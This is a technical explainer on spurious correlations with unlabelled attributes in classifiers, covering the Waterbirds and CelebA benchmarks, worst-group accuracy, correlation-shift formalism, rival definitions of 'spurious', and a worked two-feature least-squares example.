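# Spurious correlations with a hidden attribute: stating the problem and correcting a model without attribute labels

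## Background: labels, attributes and groups

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or an online comment, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers collect examples that already have the right label, called training data, and use a training procedure to adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers match those labels. Often the label is correlated with another feature of the examples, such as the scenery behind an animal, a hospital's mark on an X-ray, or a word that is common in one kind of sentence. A model can use this feature to predict the label and get most answers right, but it will then make mistakes when the feature is missing or appears with a different label. Researchers call the link between such a feature and the label a spurious correlation. Correcting the model is easier when someone has recorded whether each example has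 the feature, but usually nobody has.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate research communities study this failure under different names and mostly cite their own members. The names include "shortcut learning" and the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

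### Ordinary training

The standard training procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). For each training example xᵢ with label yᵢ, a loss function ℓ turns the model's prediction f(xᵢ) into a number, which is small when the model gives the right label a high probability and large when it does not. ERM looks for the model f that makes the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

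(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The formula weights every example equally and contains only inputs and labels. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, trace the problem to this omission of attributes. Because the optimisation ignores any accompanying attribute, a model will come to rely on one that is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn than the real evidence.

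A low average loss on the training data is useful only if the model will be used on similar data. Developers check this by holding some examples back. They use a validation set to choose between versions of a model and a test set for the final score. But examples held back from the same collection share its peculiarities. Delzer and Bender describe a pneumonia detector that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Relying on those markers would improve the detector's score on test X-rays from the same hospitals.

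### The running example: Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that is now the usual test case. They cut birds out of photographs in CUB, a collection that records each bird's species and exact outline, and pasted them onto backgrounds from Places, a collection of scene photographs. They gave seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) the label "waterbird" and every other species the label "landbird". The backgrounds showed either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

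The task is to identify the type of bird. The background is the spurious attribute, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it and may stop correlating with it later. The bird itself is the core feature, the part of the input whose relation to the label stays the same in training and in use.

Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, a group being all the examples that share one label and one attribute value. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, list their sizes in the training set:

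| Group | Training images | Share | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | majority |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | majority |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | minority |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | minority |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | |

The spurious correlation holds in majority groups but not in minority groups. A group label records which group an example belongs to, and assigning one requires knowing the example's attribute value.

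By the counts in the table, a model that ignored the bird and predicted "waterbird" whenever the picture contained water, and "landbird" otherwise, would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It would be wrong on only 240 images, so learning about birds could add at most five percentage points to its training accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each bird type on water and half on land in the validation and test sets (1,199 and 5,794 images), so that combinations rare in the training set have enough images for a reliable measurement. They could do this only because they made the images themselves, and they warn that in a typical application the validation set would be as skewed as the training set.

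### What makes a correlation spurious

Waterbirds spend their time near water, so the correlation is no accident of the dataset. Whether it is spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it is between the label and a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task as intended. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's shape would be a distraction. The intended task can't be determined from the data alone.

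The survey also separates correlations by origin. A world-induced correlation exists outside the dataset, as with birds and their habitats. A sampling-induced correlation comes from how people gathered the data. If every waterbird picture came from a photographer who signs the prints, and no landbird picture did, the signature would predict the label perfectly within the dataset but would not help identify birds anywhere else. The distinction matters for hidden attributes because someone who knows about birds may well think of habitat in advance, but that knowledge would not help them guess that a signature matters.

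Researchers disagree somewhat over whether the strength of the correlation belongs in the definition. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a correlation can be perfect and still spurious. Waterbirds supports this objection, since the background predicts the label 95% of the time in the training data.

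A correlation between an attribute and a label in the data also differs from a model's reliance on the attribute, which is the degree to which changing only the attribute changes the model's prediction. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give the example of a large collection of sentence pairs in which the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. They point out that this does not show whether a model trained on those pairs uses the word.

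### Ways in which an attribute can be unknown

Groups are easy to form when the attribute is labelled. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, every face is labelled as male or not, so anyone who suspects that a hair-colour classifier relies on gender can use those labels to sort the pictures into groups.

This is rare outside the benchmarks. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write that in settings such as healthcare, the subpopulations a model fails on are often "unlabeled, partially observed, or not known in advance", which are three different problems.

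An attribute can be known but unlabelled. For example, a developer may suspect that the background in a set of bird pictures is spuriously correlated with the label, but have no record of which background each picture has. Annotating the pictures would solve this. The main obstacle is cost, though Gourabathina and colleagues add that such labels can also be noisy. Even without annotating the whole training set, the developer can photograph some ducks in a forest and test the model on them.

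Partial observation means that a dataset has labels for some of the relevant groups but not others. A clinical dataset, for example, might list age and sex but omit the type of scanner. The developer then has group labels but may not realise that those labels leave out the group that matters.

Attribute labels may also be missing because nobody has thought of the attribute. Delzer and Bender describe an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Annotators could not have labelled the tag beforehand because nobody knew it was relevant. The relevant groups can also emerge late. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when new variants, vaccination and changes in treatment kept altering which groups of patients mattered clinically.

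In any of these conditions, a spurious attribute is called hidden if its value is missing for the examples at hand. A developer who can name the attribute can collect counterexamples, but otherwise has to find it first or correct the model without knowing what the attribute is.

### Three measures of accuracy

Suppose a bird classifier gets the following results on a test set of 1,000 images with roughly the same mix as the Waterbirds training data. The numbers are invented.

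| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 686 | 98% |
| Waterbird on water | 240 | 228 | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Waterbird on land | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 952 | 95.2% |

Average accuracy is the share of all images that the model classifies correctly, here 95.2%. Group-balanced accuracy is the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies, here 77.0%. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this "adjusted accuracy". Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four, here 40%, for waterbirds photographed on land. That is worse than random guessing, but it barely lowers the average because those images make up only 2% of the test set. Sagawa and colleagues measured a similar gap on the actual Waterbirds dataset, where an ERM model had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

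The model that looks only at the background scores 95% on average with the training set's mix of groups, but its group-balanced score is 50% and its score on the worst group is 0%.

Worst-group accuracy has become the main measure in this field, but it can change a lot with a few answers when the worst group is small. In the table, the 40% is based on 20 pictures, so two more correct answers would have made it 50%.

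Published averages also depend on how the tester weighted the groups. The Waterbirds test set splits each bird type evenly between the backgrounds, but it has more landbirds than waterbirds, so the four groups are unequal in size. If the 740 landbirds and 260 waterbirds in the invented test set had each been split evenly between land and water, the model would have averaged 81.6% with the same four group accuracies. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this problem by computing each group's accuracy, then weighting the groups by their share of the training set. Averages from two papers may not be comparable unless both weighted the groups the same way.

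### The other datasets, and how benchmarks hide the attribute

Five more datasets recur in the literature.

- CelebA: portraits of celebrities, where the label is blond or not blond, the attribute is gender, and blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
- MultiNLI: pairs of sentences, where the label is whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is whether the second contains a negation word such as "never".
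- CivilComments: online comments, where the label is toxic or not toxic and the attribute is which of eight demographic identities the comment mentions.
- CheXpert: chest X-rays from Stanford's medical centre, where the label is whether the image shows any disease and the attribute is the patient's combination of race and gender.
- Coloured MNIST: handwritten digits that researchers have tinted so that the colour goes with the label.

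Coloured MNIST is a family of datasets, so scores on "coloured MNIST" from different papers may not be comparable. In the original, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the digits are red or green and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses only the digits 1 and 8, and Garg and colleagues use five classes with five colours.

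CelebA does not fit the four-group pattern of Waterbirds very well. In its training set, 94% of blond people are women, but people who are not blond divide almost evenly into 71,629 women and 66,874 men. The correlation is almost entirely among blond people, and the largest group, women who are not blond, is strictly speaking an exception to it.

Yang and colleagues doubt that spurious correlation is the main difficulty in some of these datasets. They mark it as present in Waterbirds and CelebA, but for MultiNLI, CivilComments and CheXpert they list other problems, chiefly that some attribute values are much rarer than others. A good score on those three may therefore have little to do with breaking a link between attribute and label.

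The makers of all these benchmarks know the attribute, so a tester can withhold it from the method, let the method correct the model, and then use the attribute to compute worst-group accuracy. Testers vary in how much they withhold. Yang and colleagues distinguish settings in which the method may see the attribute in both the training and the validation data, only in the validation data, or in neither, and they call the last the hardest and most realistic. Researchers still test methods this way. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026), for example, reports results on coloured MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

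Withholding a benchmark's attribute labels simulates an attribute that is known but unlabelled. It simulates an unnoticed attribute, such as the copyright tag, less well, because the people who chose the benchmark, and often those who designed the method, knew about the attribute from the start. Worst-group accuracy also covers only the groups that the benchmark's makers defined. If a method stopped a bird classifier from relying on the background but left it relying on, say, the sharpness of the pasted outline, the classifier's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds could still be high.

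## Writing the problem down

Each example is a triple (x, y, a), where x is the input, y is its label and a is the value of its spurious attribute. For a Waterbirds picture, x is the pixels, y is "waterbird" or "landbird", and a is the background, "water" or "land". The training set contains only the pairs (x, y), so the background is visible in x but not labeled.

### Two distributions that differ in one factor

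The training examples come from a distribution p(x, y, a), which splits into two factors:

p(x, y, a) = p(y, a) · p(x | y, a)

The factor p(y, a) gives the share of each group, such as 1.2% for waterbirds on land. The factor p(x | y, a) describes how inputs vary within a group, for example which species, poses and kinds of forest appear among the waterbirds on land.

When the label and the attribute are both binary, the correlation strength ρ roughly summarizes p(y, a). It is the share of examples in which the attribute takes the value that usually goes with the label. In the Waterbirds training set ρ is 0.95, and it would be 0.5 if each bird type were split evenly between the backgrounds. But ρ can be misleading. It is only about 0.55 in CelebA, despite a strong correlation among blond people, because that correlation is missing among the far more numerous people who are not blond.

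Once deployed, the classifier is applied to examples from a different distribution, q(x, y, a). In a correlation shift, the group shares change, so q(y, a) differs from p(y, a), but the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same, so q(x | y, a) = p(x | y, a).

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, call this "expanded label shift" and point out that it breaks both of the usual assumptions about changing data. Covariate shift holds p(y | x) fixed, but a blurred bird on water is probably a waterbird in the training set and much less likely to be one where landbirds often appear on water. Label shift holds p(x | y) fixed, which fails because a typical waterbird picture looks different once half the waterbirds are in forests. Label shift does hold if the pair (y, a) counts as a single label with four values, so Sun and colleagues could reuse existing label-shift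 methods, though they needed recorded attributes for the training data.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* considers a family of distributions that differ only in how the attribute correlates with the label. Even the exact p(y | x) of one distribution can predict worse on another than a guess that ignores the input.

### What the two assumptions rule out

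Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, reduce the problem to two assumptions about use. With K labels and L attribute values in the training data, they are:

1. q(y, a) = 1 / (K · L) for every combination of those labels and values.
2. q(x | y, a) = p(x | y, a).

The first assumption makes all groups equally common, so the labels are also equally common and are independent of the attribute. It excludes labels and attribute values that never occurred in training, such as a desert background in Waterbirds, but it allows a group to be missing from training if its label and its attribute value each occur somewhere. Few real uses have equally common groups. For example, a hospital's patients aren't split evenly between those with and without pneumonia. The assumption is therefore better read as a decision to give every group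 the same weight than as a forecast.

The second assumption rules out changes inside a group. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested what happens when it fails. They used group DRO, a training method from Sagawa and colleagues that minimises the loss of the worst group and needs group labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on the ordinary CelebA split. Jo and colleagues then changed the group of blond men, keeping only those without glasses in the training set and only those with glasses in the test set. Worst-group accuracy fell to 59.8%, even though all the group labels were correct.

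In their version for Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in the training set and all seabirds in the test set. Group DRO's score seemed to improve under this shift, from 90.6% to 91.7%. Jo and colleagues trace this to three species that the original dataset mislabels as waterbirds. With the labels corrected, the unshifted score is 94.1%, so the shift did do some harm.

Whether the second assumption holds depends on what a includes. If a recorded both gender and glasses, the CelebA change would only alter group shares, though one group would have no training examples. Assuming that p(x | y, a) stays fixed therefore partly means assuming that a covers every relevant factor that will change. When the attribute is hidden, there is no list of what a covers to check this against.

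### The goal in two forms

Write Acc(y, a) for a classifier's accuracy on one group. The two goals are to make one of these as large as possible:

- Group-balanced accuracy: (1 / (K · L)) · Σ Acc(y, a), summed over all groups.
- Worst-group accuracy: the smallest Acc(y, a).

Under the two assumptions above, group-balanced accuracy is simply the accuracy the classifier will have in use. Worst-group accuracy needs only the second assumption, and it covers every possible set of group shares. To see why, let R(g) be the average loss on group g, and let w(g) be the group's share in use, so that the shares are non-negative and sum to 1. Then:

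Σ w(g) · R(g) ≤ Σ w(g) · max R = max R

Giving the worst group a share of 1 and the others 0 turns the inequality into an equality.

So the worst loss over all mixtures of the groups equals the loss on the worst single group. Sagawa and colleagues state the result as a fact about linear programmes, whose optimum always lies at a corner. The argument works for accuracy too, with the minimum in place of the maximum. It fails if R(g) changes along with the shares, as it did for the men with glasses.

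The invented classifier in the background section had group accuracies of 98%, 95%, 75% and 40%. Its accuracy can't fall below 40% however the four groups are mixed, and it falls that low only if every picture shows a waterbird on land, which is an unusual case to prepare for. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) considers only shifts that keep the share of each label fixed, because a change in those shares affects a model's loss even when there is no spurious correlation. If half the pictures show waterbirds, the worst such shift puts all the waterbirds on land and all the landbirds on water, and the invented classifier scores (40% + 75%) / 2 = 57.5%. Worst-group accuracy is therefore more cautious than a developer needs if only the correlation can change.

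A recent formulation for language models replaces the worst-case objective with a stability requirement. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* seeks the best classifier among those whose risk does not depend on the relation between attribute and label. Choosing the best is necessary because a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly stable. The paper assumes that the attribute is known, and its example is predicting occupation from a biography, with gender as the attribute.

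All of these goals refer to a. Someone who has only the pairs (x, y) can state them but can't compute them.

### How the attribute enters the prediction

Yang and colleagues separate the attribute's contribution to a prediction from everything else. They treat the input as made up of core features, written c here, and the attribute a. Replacing x by (c, a) in Bayes' rule gives P(y | x) = P(c, a | y) · P(y) / P(c, a). Splitting each joint probability in two gives:

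P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] · [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] · P(y)

The first bracket is the evidence from the bird itself. The second, the attribute term, measures how much more common this background is for label y than for birds that look like this one in general. The last factor is how common the label is.

The Waterbirds counts show how large the attribute term can be. If a bird is so blurred that it could equally well be either type, and the background is unrelated to the bird's appearance within each type, the first bracket is 1. For the label "waterbird", P(y) is 1,113 / 4,795, or 23%. On a water background, the attribute term is 0.950 / 0.259, or 3.67, and the probability of "waterbird" is 85%. On a land background, the term is 0.068 and the probability is 1.6%. In a test set where each type is split evenly between the backgrounds, the term is 1 and the background should make no difference.

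When a bird is plainly a duck, c already determines the label, so also knowing y gives no more information about the background, and the attribute term is exactly 1. The formula describes an ideal classifier, which would use the background only for unclear birds, but a trained network can use it for clear birds as well.

When there are several attributes, Yang and colleagues assume that the attributes are independent of one another, both overall and given the label and core features. This lets them replace the attribute term with a product that has one factor per attribute. An attribute unrelated to the label contributes a factor of 1.

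### Four definitions and an objection

The formal model includes no criterion for which attributes count as "spurious", and published definitions disagree. The background in Waterbirds is a useful test of these definitions, first at ρ = 0.95 and then at ρ = 1, where every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land.

Read literally, the word "non-predictive" in the definition by Ye and colleagues excludes the background. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) uses the milder phrase "not truly predictive", which is probably what Ye and colleagues mean too. Their definition also requires a one-to-many mapping, in which one attribute value occurs with more than one label. Water occurs with both bird types at ρ = 0.95 but only with waterbirds at ρ = 1, so the definition no longer applies there. Because of this case, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that the strength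 of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious. The objection seems right to the extent that a perfect correlation is the most dangerous kind, because the training data then contain no counterexample.

Ravuru and Srivastava call the correlation between a label y and an attribute value a spurious whenever P(y | a) differs from P(y). The background meets this definition at both strengths, but so does the shape of the bird's bill, which also correlates with bird type. The definition covers every correlation, so it doesn't distinguish the core feature from the background. In practice, they narrow it by having a language model propose only surface patterns that the task does not logically require. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, explains why some such narrowing is unavoidable in text. Almost every individual feature will correlate with the label, so finding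 the correlations that could harm a model requires knowledge of the subject.

The factorisation leads to a third definition, from Yang and colleagues, in which a correlation is spurious when P(a | y, c) is much larger than P(a | c) in training and equal to it in the test data. For unclear birds, the background meets this definition at both strengths. For a clear duck, the two probabilities are equal even in training, so the definition misses the birds that a good classifier should get right without help if it is applied picture by picture. It also makes spuriousness depend on where the model will be used.

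Under a causal definition, an attribute is spurious if changing it and leaving everything else alone would not change the label. A duck pasted onto a forest background is still a duck, so the background is spurious however strongly it correlates with the label. Veitch and colleagues write x(a) for the input as it would have been with attribute value a, and call a classifier f counterfactually invariant if f(x(a)) = f(x(a′)) for all pairs of values. They call an association "purely spurious" if, once the attribute is known, the part of the input that the attribute does not affect (the bird, in Waterbirds) is enough to estimate the label.

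| Definition of "spurious" | Background, ρ = 0.95 | Background, ρ = 1 | Shape of the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues: not predictive, and one value occurs with several labels | yes, on the milder reading | no | no |
| Ravuru and Srivastava: the attribute changes the label's probability | yes | yes | yes |
| Yang and colleagues: large attribute term in training but not in the test data | yes, for unclear birds | yes, for unclear birds | no |
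| Causal: changing the attribute would not change the label | yes | yes | no |
| *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*: irrelevant to the intended task | yes | yes | no |

The causal definition works best on Waterbirds and less well on language. In MultiNLI the word "never" is correlated with contradiction, but deleting it from "she never left" reverses the meaning and may well change the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which do affect the true label, are the more common kind in language tasks. A classifier that ignored them would make mistakes, so the aim must be to stop the model from predicting the label from the word alone.

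Ye and colleagues' mapping condition also appears in the causal theory, but as an assumption of a theorem. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant classifier also performs best in the worst case if the association is purely spurious, certain conditions on the causal structure hold, and every attribute value in the data occurs with at least two labels. At ρ = 1 the background is still spurious by the causal definition, but the guarantee no longer applies. Using the condition this way is sensible, since it limits what the data can support without changing what "spurious" means.

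Most researchers don't use a formal definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and recorded why each treated a correlation as spurious. In 44% of the papers the reason was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it is harmful, and in 18% that a person would not use it. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causation. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and usually reflects what the developer intended. A procedure can therefore find candidates for a hidden attribute in the data, but someone who knows the classifier's purpose has to judge whether they are spurious.

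### Modelling choices

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) gives each example a single binary attribute, which makes four groups when there are two labels. Each additional binary attribute doubles the number of groups. With ten attributes there would be 2,048 groups, and the 4,795 Waterbirds training images would average about two per group. Tsirigotis and colleagues observe that no realistic dataset can cover all the combinations in natural data. The single-attribute model is easier to work with, but it leaves out every other attribute the classifier might rely on.

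**Categories or a continuous scale.** Groups need discrete labels and attribute values. In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) study tasks where the label is a number, such as estimating the temperature from a webcam's picture of the sky, with the camera's identity as the attribute. They must divide the temperature range into bins before counting groups, and different bins give different groups.

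Classification and regression also produce different kinds of error. Xu and colleagues built two tasks with the same correlation from handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. When naming digits, the model was either nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a given combination of digit and colour. When estimating the angle of a rotated digit, its error grew smoothly as the angle moved away from those usual for that colour. A worst-group score for a task like this depends on how the angles are divided into bins. The same difficulty would arise with a continuous attribute, such as the brightness of a photograph.

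**Whether the label causes the input.** In some problems, the label causes the input. For example, MultiNLI's writers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. Researchers call this the anti-causal setting, and both Tsirigotis and colleagues and Sun and colleagues assume it. In other problems, the input causes the label. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting how many readers will vote a product review helpful, where the text causes the votes.

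The assumption that p(x | y, a) stays fixed is natural in the anti-causal setting, where label and attribute together produce the input. When the input causes the label, whether the assumption holds depends on where the correlation came from. If it came from selection, with examples included or left out according to their label and attribute alone, the group shares change but the inputs within each group do not. If it came from confounding, in which an outside factor influences both label and attribute, the assumption can fail. For example, people who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes and also more likely to vote a review helpful. If the mix of products then changes, the reviews within a group can change as well.

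The causal direction also determines which independence condition a counterfactually invariant classifier must satisfy in the data. In the anti-causal setting, its output must be independent of the attribute among examples with the same label. When the input causes the label and the association comes from confounding alone, its output must be independent of the attribute overall. These conditions generally conflict. In the Waterbirds training set, a perfect classifier would label 85% of the pictures with water and 1.6% of those with land as waterbirds. It would meet the first condition but badly violate the second, so training it towards the second would cause mistakes.

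Veitch and colleagues tested this by training BERT, a language model, with a penalty for breaking one condition or the other. On MultiNLI, an anti-causal problem, the penalty for the first condition raised worst-group accuracy considerably, but the penalty for the second did not improve it. On anti-causal product reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the attribute. Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a classifier can satisfy it and still change its answer when someone edits the attribute. Checking either condition requires attribute values or a stand-in for them.

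If every group occurs in training, even in tiny numbers, someone who knows the groups can weight each example by 1 / p(y, a) so that all groups count equally. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land would get a weight of about 86 and each landbird on land about 1.4. Weighting can't make up for a group that is missing from training, because there are no examples to weight.

Tsirigotis and colleagues built a test of this from photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects. The training pictures included every shape and every colour but only some of the combinations, perhaps red cubes and blue spheres but no blue cubes. Most existing methods for unrecorded attributes did no better than ERM, but their own method, which uses logit adjustment, outperformed it.

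Predicting an unseen combination of label and attribute requires an extra assumption about how the two act together. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) assumes that each contributes a separate term to the log-probability of an input, apart from a normalising constant. It proves that a model can then extend to certain new combinations of values it has already seen. Neither approach can handle an attribute value that never occurred in training. If the correlation is perfect and the attribute is hidden, a rule about birds and a rule about backgrounds may fit the pairs (x, y) equally well.

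### Correlation in the data and reliance by the model

Except for counterfactual invariance, the definitions above describe the data or the task, not what a particular trained model does. Reliance on a is a property of the classifier f, so it can persist when the correlation in p(y, a) is gone. On the Waterbirds test set, for example, y and a are uncorrelated, but a model trained on the skewed pictures still makes the mistakes it learned.

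Surner and colleagues measure reliance with pairs of inputs that show the same content and differ only in the attribute, such as one digit in two colours:

δ = (number of pairs whose two predictions differ) / (number of pairs)

A classifier that ignores the colour has δ = 0, and one that uses only the colour and gives each colour a different answer has δ = 1. The formula does not involve p(y, a). However, δ does not detect cases where the attribute shifts the model's probabilities without changing its answer. Making the pairs also requires knowing which attribute to change.

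Models often don't use attributes that correlate with a label. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on the same sentence pairs from MultiNLI and tested ten features that correlate with a label. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. When they classified the sentiment of reviews, they found correlated features, but the model used none of them, and correcting the model for those features brought no benefit. A correlation in a dataset therefore means only that a model might rely on the attribute. Correction has to target that reliance, and weakening the correlation in the training data is one possible way to do so.

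Even reliance is not always a fault. Sun and colleagues compare it with a doctor's use of background rates: a positive test means less if the disease is rare among patients like this one. If a developer knows the new group shares q(y, a), the best prediction uses the attribute with its new meaning:

q(y, a | x) ∝ p(y, a | x) · q(y, a) / p(y, a)

Sun and colleagues estimate q(y, a) from unlabelled examples collected where the model will be used. On coloured MNIST and CheXpert, their adjusted classifiers did better than classifiers trained to ignore the attribute, especially where the correlation in the new data was strong in either direction. But the method needs a model of p(y, a | x), and therefore training examples with recorded attributes. A developer without those labels can't make the adjustment, so predictions that rely on the attribute are reliable only to the extent that the training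 correlation still holds.

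## Working out how the model fails when the correlation changes

How much accuracy a classifier loses when the correlation shifts depends on how heavily it relies on the attribute. Both quantities can be calculated exactly in a small enough model. Garg and colleagues describe such a model in an appendix, where they compare classifiers built for separate groups. The same model also shows what ordinary training does.

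### A worked example with two features

Code the label y and the attribute a as +1 or −1, with both labels equally common. For Waterbirds, y = +1 would mean a waterbird and a = +1 a water background. The classifier sees neither directly. It receives two numbers, an attribute feature s and a core feature c:

s = 2a + noise

c = y + noise

Each noise term is an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The attribute feature is clearer than the core feature because its two possible means are 4 apart, while those of the core feature are only 2 apart. The correlation strength ρ in training is 0.95, so the average of a · y is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

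A least-squares classifier computes a score, w_s · s + w_c · c, and predicts the sign of the score. Training picks the two weights that minimise the average of (y − score)². This is ERM with squared error as the loss, and it needs only five averages:

- s² averages 4 + 1 = 5, and c² averages 1 + 1 = 2.
- s · y averages 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and c · y averages 1.
- s · c averages 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives two equations:

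5 w_s + 1.8 w_c = 1.8

1.8 w_s + 2 w_c = 1

The solution is w_s = 1.8 / 6.76 = 0.266 and w_c = 1.76 / 6.76 = 0.260. The weights are nearly equal, but reversing the attribute changes the score by 4 × 0.266 = 1.07, about twice the 0.52 change that reversing the label causes through the core feature.

For an example with y = +1 in a majority group, the score has mean 2 × 0.266 + 0.260 = 0.793. In a minority group the attribute counts against the label, and the mean is −0.532 + 0.260 = −0.272. The noise gives the score a standard deviation of √(0.266² + 0.260²) = 0.372 in both cases. Write Φ(t) for the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below t. The accuracies are then:

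- majority groups: Φ(0.793 / 0.372) = Φ(2.13) = 98.3%
- minority groups: Φ(−0.272 / 0.372) = Φ(−0.73) = 23.2%

The results for y = −1 are the same by symmetry. The classifier's accuracy on minority examples is well below 50%, although a classifier using only the core feature would get Φ(1) ≈ 84.1% of them right.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) derives a general formula of this kind, in which the worst group's error is Φ(a − c). Here a is the classifier's alignment with the attribute multiplied by how far the attribute separates the groups, and c is the same product for the core feature. In the worked example, a is 1.43 and c is 0.70, and Φ(0.73) gives the 76.8% error again.

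### Accuracy as a straight line

Now keep the classifier fixed and let the correlation strength in use take another value, ρ′. Only the group shares change, not the group accuracies:

accuracy = 0.983 ρ′ + 0.232 (1 − ρ′) = 0.232 + 0.751 ρ′

| ρ′ in use | Least-squares classifier | Attribute feature alone | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 94.6% | 93.0% | 84.1% |
| 0.81 | 84.1% | 79.6% | 84.1% |
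| 0.50 | 60.8% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| 0.05 | 27.0% | 7.0% | 84.1% |

Accuracy falls by three-quarters of a percentage point for each percentage point by which the correlation weakens. It equals the core-only classifier's constant 84.1% at ρ′ = (0.841 − 0.232) / 0.751 = 0.81, and above that value relying on the attribute gives higher average accuracy. A developer who was sure that ρ′ would never fall below 0.85, and who cared only about average accuracy, would have no reason to remove the attribute from this classifier, but one who cared about the minority groups would have a reason to remove it at any value of ρ′.

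The slope also measures how much the classifier relies on the attribute. Suppose we reverse an example's attribute and keep its label and both noise terms fixed. Because w_s is positive, the prediction changes exactly when it is right with the agreeing attribute and wrong with the opposing one. This happens in 98.3% − 23.2% = 75.1% of cases, so the pair measure δ from the previous section is 0.751. In a more complicated model, reversing the attribute may correct some predictions and spoil others, in which case the accuracy gap between the groups is only a lower bound on δ.

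The training correlation determines how steep the line is. Repeating the calculation for a general ρ, with m = 2ρ − 1, gives weights in the ratio 2m to 5 − 4m².

| ρ in training | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.80 | 94.4% | 62.1% |
| 0.90 | 97.3% | 39.7% |
| 0.95 | 98.3% | 23.2% |
| 0.99 | 98.7% | 11.3% |

Minority accuracy falls below one half once ρ passes 0.86. Most of the drop happens at correlations well short of perfect, while majority accuracy hardly changes once ρ passes 0.90. These figures use exact averages, as if the training set were infinite, so more data of the same kind would not improve them.

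### First cause: the attribute carries real information

In the worked example the core feature is noisy, so the attribute helps predict the label, as it does when a bird is blurred. Any procedure designed for accuracy on the training distribution should therefore use the attribute.

The core feature contributes 2c to the log-odds of y = +1, the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities. If the attribute could be read without error, a = +1 would contribute ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. On a water background, the ideal predictor would therefore choose "waterbird" unless c is below −1.47. It would be right on 99.3% of majority examples and 31.8% of minority examples, or 96.0% overall at ρ = 0.95. No classifier that uses only s and c can do better than 96.0% on the training distribution. The least-squares classifier already reaches 94.6%, so better training could raise its accuracy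 there by at most about 1.4 percentage points.

The ideal predictor differs from the linear one in that it limits how much the attribute can contribute. The background can add no more than 2.94, however watery it is, so a very clear bird outweighs it. A linear score has no such limit, which is partly why the linear classifier does worse on the minority.

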